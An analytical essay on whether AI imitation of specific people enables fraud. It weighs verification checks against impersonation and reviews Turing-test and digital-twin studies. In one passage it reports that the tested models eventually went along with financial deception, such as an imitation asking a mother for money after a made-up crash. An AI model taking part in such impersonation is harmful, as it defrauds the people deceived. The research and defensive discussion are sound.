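In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or phishing, so the main defences have to be downstream, where the email arrives. The same seems true of impersonation. A request to write like Ruth could come from a fraudster or from Ruth herself, wanting help with her email. Educated Guesswork's *AI security policy* reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason, which is that sophisticated users can switch to unrestricted open models.

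For phishing, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend email filters, browser protections, secure operating systems and staff training, which they say have become effective against human attackers over decades. Some of these could weaken as imitation improves. A filter that looks for suspicious wording and an employee trained to spot clumsy English are both less likely to catch a good imitation of Ruth. The argument is stronger for checks that require something the imitator doesn't have, such as her telephone.

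### What each check proves

If the bookkeeper rings Ruth on a number he already has, he learns whether the person who answers that phone made the request. A cloned voice doesn't help a fraudster who never receives the call. Calling takes a few minutes and may be embarrassing, but most large American firms say they do it. For its *Payments Fraud and Control Survey Report*, AFP (2026) surveyed 465 corporate finance staff, about 60% of them at organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion. It found that 94% of the organisations verify transfer requests by calling a contact on a number from official records, and 63% rate this very effective. These answers describe policies, though, and staff may skip the call when they are busy.

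One respondent's staff called to confirm a client's new bank details, but they used the number in the fraudster's email. They avoided a loss only by luck, because their system failed to save the new details and the fraudster's account couldn't accept a wire transfer they sent later. Calling back also fails if the criminal controls the phone. Among organisations that reported fraud through mobile phones, 36% had received texts from a known number on a compromised device. When a supplier is new, staff also have no known number to call.

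Families can use an agreed passphrase. If Ruth's sister gets a desperate call asking for money, she asks for the word the family chose last summer. The right answer proves only that the caller knows the word. A passphrase is easy to set up, but it's unclear how many families have one. The nearest figure in AFP's survey is for organisations, 42% of which use passcodes known only to the two parties to a wire transfer, making this much rarer than calling back. If Ruth's sister is frightened, she may forget to ask for the word, or accept the excuse that the caller has forgotten it. And if the family agreed the word by text message, an AI imitator that retrieves passages from Ruth's old messages might find it.

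Two-person approval proves that a second employee agreed to the payment, but it doesn't establish who requested it. It helps only if the second employee checks something the first one didn't. Suppose each of them misses a fraud 20% of the time. If they check independently, both miss it 4% of the time, but if the second just trusts the first, the figure stays at 20%. The closest measure in AFP's survey is sign-off by senior management above a certain sum, which 94% of organisations require. Requiring a second approval delays payments, and a business with one person in the office can't do it. A fraudster can also ask for slightly less than the threshold, or pose as the senior manager so that the request seems already approved. In another account from the survey, a scammer took over a supplier's mailbox and sent false invoices, which passed through every normal approval step.

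With signed messages, the bookkeeper doesn't have to judge the writing. Ruth's device holds a private key (a long secret number) and uses it to compute a code from each message. Anyone with her matching public key can verify the code, and changing one digit of the account number makes the verification fail. Imitating Ruth's writing doesn't help a fraudster produce a valid code. Signing would help against interception, since 39% of organisations in AFP's survey reported receiving genuine emails that fraudsters had intercepted. It wouldn't help against someone using her unlocked laptop, because the signature proves only that her key signed the message. Mail servers routinely sign email for a whole company, but a fraudster who registers a lookalike company address can have his mail signed too. Personal signatures on ordinary email remain unusual, so a missing one alarms nobody. They are probably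 unusual because both people have to set up keys and look after them.

Provenance labels apply the same technique to pictures, sound and video. C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, attaches a signed record of which device or program made a file and any later edits. Simon, Altay and Mercier expected journalists to need such methods. A valid label shows that the record still matches the file, but not that the person in the video is telling the truth or that the camera wasn't pointed at a screen. Camera and software makers have to build the labels in, and some have. But a screenshot or an upload can remove the label, and as long as most genuine files have none, a missing label is little evidence that a file is fake. Live phone calls and short chat messages normally wouldn't have one.

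The newest proposal is the personhood credential, which *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes as a digital token that a trusted body, such as a government, gives to each eligible person at most once. The holder can use it to prove to a website that they are human without revealing who they are. The scheme relies on AI systems being unable to turn up in person or break modern cryptography. It wouldn't help the bookkeeper spot an impersonator, because a fraudster is human too. It could still hinder someone contacting a thousand bookkeepers through automated accounts, since a platform could limit how much each credential holder does. Its risks include shutting out people who can't get a credential and giving its issuers too much power. Adler and colleagues mention a related scheme in British Columbia, but in 2024 they were still asking governments to fund pilots,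 and there is little sign that the bookkeeper will meet such a credential at work in 2026.

They also warn against relying on selfies for identity checks and list live video calls among the countermeasures that often fall short. Asking Ruth to turn her camera on makes the imitation harder, but it doesn't verify that the person on the call is Ruth.

### Six years of British losses

If checks matter more than imitation quality, losses from impersonation could fall even as the technology improves. Something like this has happened in Britain. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, covers fraud in which a criminal tricks the victim into sending the money. The figures are in millions of pounds.

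| Year | Posing as a chief executive or senior manager | False invoices and changed bank details | Posing as police or bank staff | All such fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4.8 | 68.8 | 90.9 | 420.7 |
| 2021 | 12.7 | 56.7 | 137.3 | 583.2 |
| 2022 | 13.4 | 49.5 | 109.8 | 485.2 |
| 2023 | 11.6 | 50.3 | 78.9 | 459.7 |
| 2024 | 11.9 | 43.1 | 67.9 | 484.0 |
| 2025 | 5.6 | 41.3 | 55.5 | 576.4 |

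Losses in all three impersonation columns have fallen since ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The total rose by 19% in 2025, but mostly because of investment scams, false sales and advance fees. In many of those frauds the victim has never dealt with the other party before, so there is no genuine contact to call and check with.

This is decent evidence against the idea that better imitation automatically means bigger losses, but weaker evidence that checks reduced those losses. UK Finance thinks public campaigns and warnings during payment probably explain the fall in police and bank impersonation, but it also wants technology and telecoms companies to pay more towards fraud, so it has an interest in showing that banks have done their part. Criminals may simply have moved to frauds that pay better. The tables count only successful frauds, so they can't show whether criminals made fewer attempts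 or failed more often. BioCatch, a company that sells fraud detection, writes in a foreword to the report that scam attempts at nine British institutions rose 62% in 2025, but that figure covers scams of every kind. Only the second column is mainly about impersonating a particular person, and it rests on 197 cases in 2025, few enough that one very large fraud could reverse the trend.

The consumer group Which? responded to the same report by blaming increasingly sophisticated, AI-driven scams. It pointed to growth in transfers outside the compulsory refund scheme, such as international ones, where losses rose 40% in 2025. The British tables don't record whether the criminal used AI, so they can't settle that disagreement.

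Figures from elsewhere are less encouraging but also less specific. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026) covers fraudulent payments in general. In the United States, Nacha's *Business Email Compromise Attempts Rose Sharply in 2025, Report Finds* (2026) compares AFP's last two surveys, in which the share of organisations experiencing attempted or actual business email compromise rose from 63% to 74%. That share includes firms that caught every forged email.

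### Familiarity and delay

One reply to all this is that people skip checks when the voice or the writing already feels familiar. Let $q$ be the chance that the bookkeeper believes the message, and $v$ the chance that some check then stops the payment. The fraud succeeds with probability

$$s = q(1 - v).$$

If, for illustration, $q$ is 0.4 and $v$ is 0.9, the fraud works 4% of the time. A better imitation that doubles $q$ raises this only to 8%. But if the better imitation also makes the bookkeeper less inclined to ring Ruth, so that $v$ drops to 0.6, the fraud works 32% of the time. The case for verification depends on the unstated assumption that $v$ stays the same when $q$ rises.

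That assumption is reasonable where a firm requires a call for every new bank account, whoever seems to be asking. It's much less reasonable where people check only when something feels wrong, because a good imitation keeps anything from feeling wrong. Families mostly work this way. People don't ask their sister for a passphrase when she seems to be calling about Sunday lunch, and if the caller mentions money ten minutes later, they already believe she is their sister. The two accounts from AFP's survey show checks going wrong, but not whether familiarity was the reason.

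The other reply is that defences may arrive too late. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this in a later Knight Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They expect AI to change the labour market slowly because organisations adopt it slowly, but note that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt it. They still favour strengthening society's defences over restricting models, though they concede that such efforts "are not automatic". Their examples are cyberattacks and biological weapons, but the point also applies to fraud. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that early government action on AI risks is "at least a year out of step" with progress. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay, argues that AI's gradual effects so far don't show that it will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

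How much delay matters depends on the check. Firms adopted calling back because of human impostors, and it needs no new technology, so a large company with that rule is already about as ready as it can be. Households, very small businesses and anyone waiting for signatures or personhood credentials are less ready. Newer tools seem to spread slowly even among firms, since only 17% of the organisations in AFP's survey used AI against payment fraud.

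An experiment could test the familiarity reply. With a company's consent, researchers could send its staff requests to change a supplier's bank details, some in a crude imitation of a colleague and some in a very close one, and record who calls the colleague on a known number. If staff call equally often in both groups, imitation quality matters about as little as defenders of verification think. If fewer call after the close imitation, but only where calling is optional, the remedy is to make calling compulsory. If fewer call even where it is compulsory, that would seriously weaken the defenders' view.

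Records of real frauds could also help if investigators noted whether a check was available, whether anyone carried it out, and how the criminal got past it. As imitation improves, losses should stay concentrated among people who had no check to use if verification decides the harm, but should grow at firms with the right written rules if imitation quality decides it.

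## Does imitation depend on general ability or on data about the person?

If premise 1 is right and imitating a particular person takes little general ability, a weak model trained on thousands of Ruth's messages should imitate her better than a strong model that has seen only a few. Shi and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing this for chat. They built imitations of 12 people and recruited 114 judges who knew them, from close family to slight acquaintances.

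Before each three-minute chat, the judge received a topic. Some topics, such as a favourite trip with friends, required personal knowledge, while others, such as whether a hot dog is a sandwich, didn't. The software delayed the machine's replies to match the real person's typing speed. Afterwards the judge rated the partner from 1 (definitely AI) to 7 (definitely human) and learned which it was before the next chat. Despite this feedback, the judges didn't noticeably improve at spotting the machines from round to round.

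"Memory" in the table means that the system could look things up in the person's old messages. The figures after ± are standard errors.

| System | Pass rate | Rating on general topics | Rating on personal topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted, with memory | 5.4% ± 2.2 | 2.33 | 1.82 |
| o1, prompted, with memory | 12.5% ± 3.4 | 1.77 | 2.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted, with memory | 25.0% ± 4.0 | 2.79 | 3.06 |
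| Llama, fine-tuned on 500 examples, with memory | 25.4% ± 4.5 | 3.08 | 2.53 |
| Llama, 4,000 examples, with memory | 35.1% ± 4.5 | 2.81 | 4.11 |
| Llama, about 13,000 examples, no memory | 42.1% ± 4.6 | 3.48 | 3.50 |
| Llama, about 13,000 examples, simple memory | 40.8% ± 6.8 | 2.97 | 3.94 |
| Llama, about 13,000 examples, layered memory | 44.4% ± 4.8 | 3.19 | 4.17 |
| The real person | 70.5% ± 2.7 | 4.39 | 5.05 |

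Llama here is Llama 3.1 8B, a small, free model from Meta with eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It is much less capable than the other three models on most tests, but it beat them all after less than $5 of computing.

### More messages

Going from 500 examples to 13,000 raised the pass rate by 19 percentage points, or about four points per doubling. If that continued, Llama would need over a million of someone's replies to pass as often as the real person, and few people have written that many. This estimate is very rough because it relies on three noisy measurements. The larger sets also contained more out-of-date messages, since they reached further back, to 2015 in some cases.

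Most of the gain seems to have come on personal topics. The rating on general topics, where style matters most, rose only from 3.08 to 3.19, which is well within the noise. Five hundred messages may be enough for a model to learn most of the style these judges could recognise.

Judges who often texted the person were better at spotting the machine, as were those with more experience of AI. Closeness to the person didn't significantly predict accuracy, and even siblings struggled if they rarely texted each other. Most of the judges were computer science students in their early twenties, and Shi and colleagues suspect that a more ordinary group would be easier to fool.

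### Small trained models and large untrained ones

Shi and colleagues fine-tuned the small model, Llama, but only prompted the large ones. Llama's lead could therefore come entirely from the fine-tuning, and it doesn't show that small models imitate people better than large ones. To separate the effect of model size from that of fine-tuning, somebody would have to fine-tune a large model and a small one on the same person's messages, and also test both with prompting alone.

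The three prompted models all had an example chat and the same kind of memory, so differences in their results come from the models themselves. OpenAI built o1 for difficult reasoning, but it passed half as often as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and judges gave it the lowest rating of all on general topics. Claude was better at picking up abbreviations and casual phrasing. How a company has trained its chatbot to talk may matter more for imitation than how well it reasons.

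The underlying model still matters. Shi and colleagues chose Llama because it learned conversational patterns more reliably than other models of about its size. Wellyanto and colleagues later won some rounds without fine-tuning, so prompting may have improved, but their game was too different for a direct comparison.

Premise 1 looks fairly safe for style, because a small model from 2024 with a few thousand of someone's messages can often pass as that person for three minutes. Nobody seems to have published a comparison with a current frontier model, so a stronger model might do considerably better with the same messages. That would make impersonation more convincing later, but it would still arrive early.

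### Memories

Fine-tuning alone doesn't give the model reliable memories. When a judge asked about a first expensive purchase, the version of Llama without memory described buying a 4K camera and then selling it for lack of time to use it. The judge couldn't remember this friend ever being into photography, but still rated the model 6 out of 7.

Adding memory raised Llama's rating on personal topics from 3.50 to 3.94 with simple retrieval, and to 4.17 with layered summaries. But its ratings on general topics fell, and the overall pass rate hardly changed. Shi and colleagues think small models are especially likely to bring up memories at the wrong moment because they reason less well. In one of their examples, the prompted Claude system, which uses a larger model, asks somebody's mother for help with medical bills after a crash and apologises about the car that she and the father had helped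 to buy. All the models they tested eventually went along with some kind of financial deception, although many refused at first.

General ability therefore probably helps an imitator judge when to bring up a memory, but it can't supply one that nobody recorded. For the same reason, judges identified the machines by asking about current events and the person's whereabouts, which took no technical knowledge. Asking "Are you AI?" didn't work.

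### Two studies of opinions

Opinions are harder to test in chat, so most researchers use questionnaires. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults about their lives and views for about two hours each. They then gave GPT-4o each person's transcript and asked it to answer the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, as that person would.

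The first version of the paper, which *Identity from the Outside* (2026) summarises, reported a score of 85%, against about 70% for a model that knew only demographic facts such as age and sex. The score is measured relative to people's own consistency. People who retook the survey two weeks later repeated only about four-fifths of their answers, so a score of 85% means the model matched a little under 70% of a person's answers.

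Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, got a much less encouraging result. They built twins of people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and preferences. They then recruited the same people for 19 new studies and compared them with their twins on 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms. The average correlation was 0.20, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Peng and colleagues liken this to the correlation between height and intelligence. On their measure of accuracy, the twins scored 0.748, compared with 0.746 for a model given only demographic facts and 0.734 for a model given no information about the person.

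### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Park and colleagues also reported much higher correlations, but they were measuring something else. Let $x_{iq}$ be person $i$'s answer to question $q$, and $\hat{x}_{iq}$ the twin's. The two correlations are

$$r_i = \operatorname{corr}_q(x_{iq}, \hat{x}_{iq}) \quad\text{and}\quad r_q = \operatorname{corr}_i(x_{iq}, \hat{x}_{iq}).$$

Park and colleagues calculated $r_i$, which compares one person's answers with their twin's across many questions. Peng and colleagues calculated $r_q$, which measures whether the people who gave high answers to a single question have twins that did too.

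A model can score very well on $r_i$ without any information about the person. Suppose Ruth answers three questions with 7, 2 and 5, and the average person answers 6, 1 and 4. A model that always gives the average answer correlates perfectly with Ruth. It correlates equally well with anyone else who follows the usual pattern, so it can't distinguish Ruth from them.

Something similar happened in the study by Park and colleagues. Their participants also played five economic games with real money, in which they chose, for example, how much to share with a stranger. The correlation between GPT-4o's predictions and their choices was between 0.40 and 0.51 within each person across the games, depending on the information it had about them, and between 0.03 and 0.12 across people within each game. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, calculated both kinds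 of correlation for twins built from the data Peng and colleagues used. Most correlations across people were below 0.30, while those within a person were medium to large.

The choice of measure doesn't explain everything, because GPT-4o's predictions sometimes correlated well with answers across people too. The correlation was 0.84 for whether people called themselves liberal or conservative, but only 0.04 for whether they thought a racist should be allowed to give a public speech. The interviewer had asked people directly about their political views. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contain explicit answers to about one survey question in ten, and some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. Peng and colleagues' new studies often covered subjects about which the twins had much less information.

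They also checked whether a better method could get more out of the same 500 answers. They trained a conventional statistical model on up to 650 other participants' answers to each new question, an advantage the twins didn't have, but its average correlation stayed below 0.29. The best twins reached 0.23 with GPT-4.1, and the newer GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better. The 500 answers probably didn't contain enough information about these particular opinions for any model to predict them well.

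More answers from the same person may not improve accuracy. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites an analysis by Florès in which digital twins given only demographic facts scored 0.765, and those given 500 of the person's own answers scored 0.757. The sample was too small to rule out a gain in correlation. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* reports a similar problem with personality. Models given a person's own writing often made guesses close to those they would have made about anyone.

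### A newer model or a longer interview

Park and colleagues have since revised their paper and repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5, a current frontier model more than two years newer than GPT-4o. Both models answered for the same 1,052 people, which allows a direct comparison between the effects of better data and a better model.

| What the model knew | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
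| Demographic facts | 56.2% | 60.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 68.3% | 72.8% |

People matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time, and always choosing the most popular answer would have scored 59.3%. Interview data added about 12 points with either model, and the newer model added a little over 4 points with either kind of data. The gap between the models may be slightly larger, because GPT-4o, the older one, was also given notes written from the viewpoint of various social sciences. Even so, the older model with an interview comfortably beat the newer model without one.

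In a trial with 64 participants, more thinking didn't improve Opus 5.5's score. It scored 72.4% at both medium and maximum effort, although it wrote about twelve times as much at maximum. If imitating someone's opinions meant working through each question as they would, the extra effort should have helped at least a little.

The study also includes a version of the comparison that the chat experiment lacked. Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model, scored 69.0% when prompted with the rich data and 75.2% after fine-tuning, which put it ahead of Opus 5.5. But the fine-tuning used other participants' answers to the same survey questions, which somebody imitating Ruth wouldn't normally have. When fine-tuned with demographic facts alone, the model scored only 62.2%, so it still needed the rich data about the individual.

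Opinions seem to be largely separate from style. When Park and colleagues replaced the interviews with bullet-point summaries, which removed the person's way of talking, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. Randomly deleting four-fifths of each interview reduced accuracy to 67.1%. An imitator can apparently learn many of a person's general views from a fairly short record, even one in someone else's words.

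People's actions were harder to predict than their statements. In the economic games, Opus 5.5 with the full record did no better than guessing the average choice for each game. Its choices tended to be more rational than the participants', and extra information about them didn't correct this.

### Predicting a group and predicting Ruth

The best evidence that general ability matters comes from *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), which tested 45 language models on 20 datasets of survey answers, moral choices and other human responses. Larger models did better, and models' scores correlated at 0.94 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects.

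But the models had to predict how a group would divide between the possible answers. If $P$ is the real division, $Q$ the model's prediction and $U$ an equal split between the options, the score is

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\sum_k |P_k - Q_k|}{\sum_k |P_k - U_k|}\right).$$

Suppose 80% of people would divert a runaway train to save five people, even though this would kill two. On a scale where predicting an even split scores 0 and predicting 80% scores 100, a model that predicts 70% scores 67. Even a prediction that scores 100 doesn't show whether Ruth would divert the train. Predicting a group requires broad knowledge about people, which is close to what a test like MMLU-Pro measures, but predicting Ruth requires information about how she differs from the group.

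The correlation also compares different models, and larger models trained on more text tend to do better at almost everything, so it doesn't show that reasoning itself produces better simulations. Extra thinking time brought no meaningful benefit, as in the work by Park and colleagues. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored only 40.8. Hu and colleagues found that the further training that turns a raw model into a chatbot made predictions worse on questions that divide people, where Ruth's own opinion is hardest to guess from the average.

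General ability can also make imitation worse. One task in Zhang and Ma's study tests whether an irrelevant number influences people's guesses about how many African countries there are. Three of the models gave the correct answer, 54, more than 90% of the time, whoever they were imitating. Peng and colleagues' twins also showed far more knowledge of fees and surcharges than the people they represented. Imitation may improve, since the newer DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of 16 known human biases and effects, while the other models reproduced between 5 and 7.

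For opinions, premise 1 holds mainly where Ruth has already said what she thinks, or something close to it. A modest model can then copy her view, and a better one scores a few points higher. Where she hasn't, a more capable model guesses better what people like her think, but on present evidence it gets only slightly closer to what Ruth herself thinks. Defenders of the rival view could fairly reply that questionnaires don't involve solving new problems, so these studies don't test their strongest case, the mathematician's next proof.

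## Written impersonation judged by strangers, acquaintances and close friends

A sales rep who has never met Ruth can compare her messages only with a general idea of how people write, but Ruth's sister can compare them with what she knows of most of Ruth's life. Premise 2 (that an imitation convinces the people who matter) could easily be true for the sales rep and false for the sister.

### Strangers

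Most of the evidence about strangers comes from general Turing tests, in which the machine only has to seem human. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had each judge exchange messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then pick the person. They tested GPT-4.5, the largest version of Llama 3.1, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. They instructed some of the models to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. The judges were psychology students at the University of California, San Diego, and users of Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

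The table gives the share of games in which the judge picked the machine, so chance is 50%.

| System | Prolific users | Students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 75.5% | 69.2% |
| Llama with persona | 64.7% | 45.4% |
| Llama without persona | 47.1% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 42.1% | 27.7% |
| ELIZA | 27.4% | 18.3% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 25.4% | 16.7% |

Across both groups, judges chose GPT-4.5 with the persona over a real person 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen suggest that judges compare each partner with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and that a machine can fit their idea of a person better than a real person does. They add that the human players might have done as well with the same instruction to play an introverted nineteen-year-old. This makes the 73% weak evidence about impersonating a specific person. Ruth's sister has a much more exact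 idea of Ruth than anyone has of people in general, and a machine that doesn't fit it won't convince her by seeming very human.

Models have improved quickly at the general Turing test. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), GPT-4 passed in 49.7% of games with its best prompt, compared with 66% for real people. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), the pass rates were 54% for GPT-4 and 67% for real people. Judges in both studies talked to one partner at a time.

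The persona greatly improved GPT-4.5's score, which was only 36% without it, even though the instructions still told the model to convince the judge that it was human. In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's account of the study, Bergen suggests that the models can appear human but may be worse at working out how to do so. This fits the version of the argument in which the model writes the messages but relies on a human fraudster's judgement. But Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts and seven models. Someone imitating Ruth can also try five prompts, but every prompt has to make the model sound like Ruth.

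A repeat of the test with 205 Prolific users extended the games from five minutes to fifteen. GPT-4.5 was no longer available, so GPT-5 took its place with the same persona and scored 59%, while Llama scored 56%. Tripling the time wasn't enough for strangers to pick out the machine, and judges in games with more messages were no more accurate. The fall from 73% with GPT-4.5 to 59% with GPT-5 could come from the change of model or from the extra time, and the study can't separate the two.

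All six systems did worse with the students, though GPT-4.5 still fooled them most of the time. Jones and Bergen think this may be because students share things they can ask about, such as campus slang and where to get lunch, even though the models' instructions included the current psychology courses. If so, even a little shared knowledge helps, since the students were only slightly better placed than complete strangers. I expect this is part of the explanation, but the students were also about half the age of the Prolific users, and they did better with nearly every kind of question, including those unrelated to campus.

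### People who know someone's work

Readers can know a writer's opinions and style well without having met the writer. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Eric Schwitzgebel, Anna Strasser and a colleague tested how much this familiarity helps people tell Daniel Dennett's answers from a model's. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on Dennett's writings, asked him ten philosophical questions, and collected four answers to each from the model. According to *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023), 425 people then tried to pick Dennett's answer from the five.

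People with no background in philosophy scored close to the 20% they would have got by guessing. Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time, and readers of philosophy blogs did about as well. *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of how researchers use language models, notes that the experts did less well than expected.

Some of that 51% must have been luck. If an expert either recognised Dennett, with probability $k$, or guessed among five answers, then

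$$k + \tfrac{1}{5}(1-k) = 0.51,$$

which gives a $k$ of about 0.39. On this simple model, people who had studied Dennett's work recognised him in about four answers out of ten. Real experts probably ruled out one or two answers and guessed among the rest, so the true figure may be lower.

For the timing argument, this is rather good evidence that a model doesn't need to be very capable to fool strangers. GPT-3 is far weaker than any current model and nobody would call it generally intelligent, yet ordinary readers could hardly tell its answers from Dennett's. Dennett was easier to imitate than most people, though, because he had published so much for a model to learn from. The judges also couldn't reply to the answers they read, and an expert who could have questioned the author about an odd sentence would probably have done better.

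### Friends reading single replies

Guo and colleagues compared strangers and friends by giving them the same kind of test about the same person. Their volunteer supplied some 73,000 private messages from about ten years. Seven people who had been his friends for at least three years ranked replies by how likely they were to be his. Five strangers did the same after reading a short profile of his work, education and background. The replies answered 60 questions, half of them everyday chat and half about opinions.

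The strangers favoured a system that looked up his old messages but had no fine-tuning, and they ranked its replies above his real ones. His friends ranked the real replies first, and the imitation they liked best combined stored memories with fine-tuning. This makes sense because fine-tuning mostly supplies style and retrieval mostly supplies opinions. The strangers had never seen how he writes, so they couldn't tell whether an imitation matched his style.

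One question asked whether he preferred big cities or small ones. He chose big cities, in two short sentences. The system that did so well with strangers also favoured big cities, but its reply added that he sometimes wanted to slow down and enjoy a small town. Judges ranked that reply last on average. A real person could want both, and a stranger might even find the reply more thoughtful than his actual answer.

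The differences between real and imitated replies were very unlikely to be due to chance ($p < 0.001$ for the strangers and $p = 0.006$ for the friends). But these tests are based on counts of rankings, and all the rankings came from twelve people judging one man. Someone with a less distinctive way of writing might be easier to copy. The friends also saw the real reply alongside the imitations, whereas the bookkeeper would see a single message and have to judge it from memory.

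### Friends in conversation

Wellyanto and colleagues devised a game in which friends could talk to the impostor instead of reading single replies. The researchers began with human impostors. In ten-minute chats, judges identified the real friend in 17 of 30 rounds, compared with about 15 expected by chance. Those who chose wrongly were still 72% confident on average. People may therefore be poor at recognising their friends in a text chat even when the impostor is human, at least under the rules of this game.

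The researchers then recruited twenty of the lead author's friends, who had known him for two to thirteen years, and let them believe that all the players were human. In ten rounds, the system and one of his friends both tried to impersonate him, and the judge chose the system seven times. The system lost 13 of 20 rounds against the author himself.

None of these results is distinguishable from chance ($p$ = 0.58 for the human game, 0.34 against the friends and 0.26 against the author), so they don't show that the machine imitates the author better than his friends do or worse than he does. If judges could pick out the author 65% of the time, a study would need about 85 rounds to have an 80% chance of showing that they weren't guessing. If the true rate were 57%, the rate observed in the human game, it would need more than 400.

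The order of the rounds makes the comparison even harder. A friend had already chatted with the system for a round before he had to choose between it and the author. That earlier round may have helped him notice the system's habits, or taught him to accept them as the author's. The author was also answering two chats at once in the later rounds, so he may not have written as he usually does.

The friends' observations are more informative than the scores. One saw the same greeting three times in the same format. Another saw a catchphrase near the beginning of a conversation, though the author saves it for the end. A third called the other player incompetent and got no reaction, when the author would have argued. These friends were judging when he says things and how he responds to people, which a list of his favourite words doesn't cover. The researchers suspect that their instruction to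 stay on topic made these lapses worse.

Only six of the twenty said afterwards, when asked directly, that they had suspected an AI. The rest had apparently been looking for a friend doing an impression, so they had little reason to type nonsense or tell the other player to ignore its instructions, the tactics associated with the most accurate verdicts in Jones and Bergen's games. A bookkeeper who has never thought about AI impersonation would have similarly little reason to try them.

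The system used a 2024 Google model without fine-tuning, and a current model would probably repeat itself less. It is harder to guess whether that model would also argue back at the right moment.

### Why the ban on personal questions matters

Wellyanto and colleagues banned unrelated personal questions because ones like "What did I give you for your birthday last year?" would have made the game trivial. The rule is sensible for studying how people recognise a friend's manner. However, it removes most of a close friend's advantage over an acquaintance, who also has some idea of how the person being impersonated types but is unlikely to know what he got for his birthday.

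The results therefore show how well the system could sound like him while discussing an elephant on a roof, but not how long it would have fooled a friend who was free to ask anything. Guo and colleagues' judges couldn't ask questions either, unlike those in Shi and colleagues' experiment, who identified the machines by asking about the present.

The risk of exposure builds up with each probing question, as it does with each reply. If one question exposes the imitation with probability $q$, independently of the others, the imitation survives $n$ of them with probability

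$$(1-q)^n.$$

With $q = 0.1$ and $n = 10$, this is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. The table gives the chance of surviving for a few other values, which no one has measured.

| Chance that one question exposes the imitation | 3 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94% | 82% | 67% |
| 10% | 73% | 35% | 12% |
| 30% | 34% | 3% | under 0.1% |

Strangers might be in the top row and close friends in the bottom one, in which case the same system could go undetected through ten questions from most strangers but from almost no close friends. Banning personal questions moves friends closer to the top row. Ordinary politeness does too, since few people quiz a colleague who has asked them to pay an invoice.

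Only probing questions count towards $n$, and an hour of chat about the weather might contain none. In Jones and Bergen's longer games, judges exchanged nearly three times as many messages and still couldn't identify the models, probably because most small talk wouldn't expose them.

The formula also underestimates the impostor's chances if some people are more likely than others to expose the imitation. Suppose half of Ruth's contacts never ask a question that could expose it, while the other half expose it with 20% of their questions. The average is still 10%, but the imitation survives ten questions about 55% of the time because it always gets past the first half.

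A wrong answer doesn't necessarily expose an impostor, since real people forget things too. Suppose Ruth herself would get the birthday question wrong 10% of the time and an imitation would get it wrong 50% of the time. If her sister initially thinks there is a 1% chance she's talking to an impostor, one wrong answer should raise that to only about 5%. A second wrong answer, to an equally good question, should raise it to about 20%. In an experiment where the judge knows that one of the two players is an impostor, the same mistake would be much more damaging.

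The sister doesn't have to be sure, though. A 5% chance of an impostor doesn't matter in a chat about lunch, but it is enough reason to phone before sending money.

### Spouses and parents

Very little is known about how the people closest to someone judge written impersonations of them. Guo and colleagues deliberately left out their volunteer's immediate relatives, and only male friends judged Wellyanto and colleagues' system. Shi and colleagues did include close family and found no clear effect of closeness, but no one seems to have published a separate pass rate for spouses or parents.

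In the human version of the game, judges in two of the three closest groups always found the real friend, and judges in the third never did. Wellyanto and colleagues point out that a close friend is better at spotting an impostor but also better at being one. The results hint at this, but I wouldn't put much weight on them. Each group played only three rounds, so coin tosses would give an all-or-nothing result in about a quarter of groups, close to the three in ten observed. A machine wouldn't necessarily gain from closeness in the same way, since its information about a person depends on what people wrote down.

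People who are close often don't write down what they both know. Wellyanto and colleagues noticed that basic facts about the author rarely appeared in his messages, which is partly why they also gave the system his autobiography. A fraudster with a stolen message archive wouldn't have an autobiography to add. Married couples have even less reason to text each other such facts, so when judging an impersonation, a spouse can draw on years of shared life that barely appear in the archive.

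Relatives may also be used to a different way of writing than colleagues are. An early version of the author's system that used only his WhatsApp messages, where he talked to his family, was polite and reserved. A version that used only his Tinder messages was aggressively flirty. The finished system searched all six of his messaging platforms together. If Ruth's imitator does the same, it may write to her mother the way Ruth writes to colleagues, which her mother wouldn't recognise. Someone who has Ruth's messages with her family could probably fix this fairly easily by retrieving only those.

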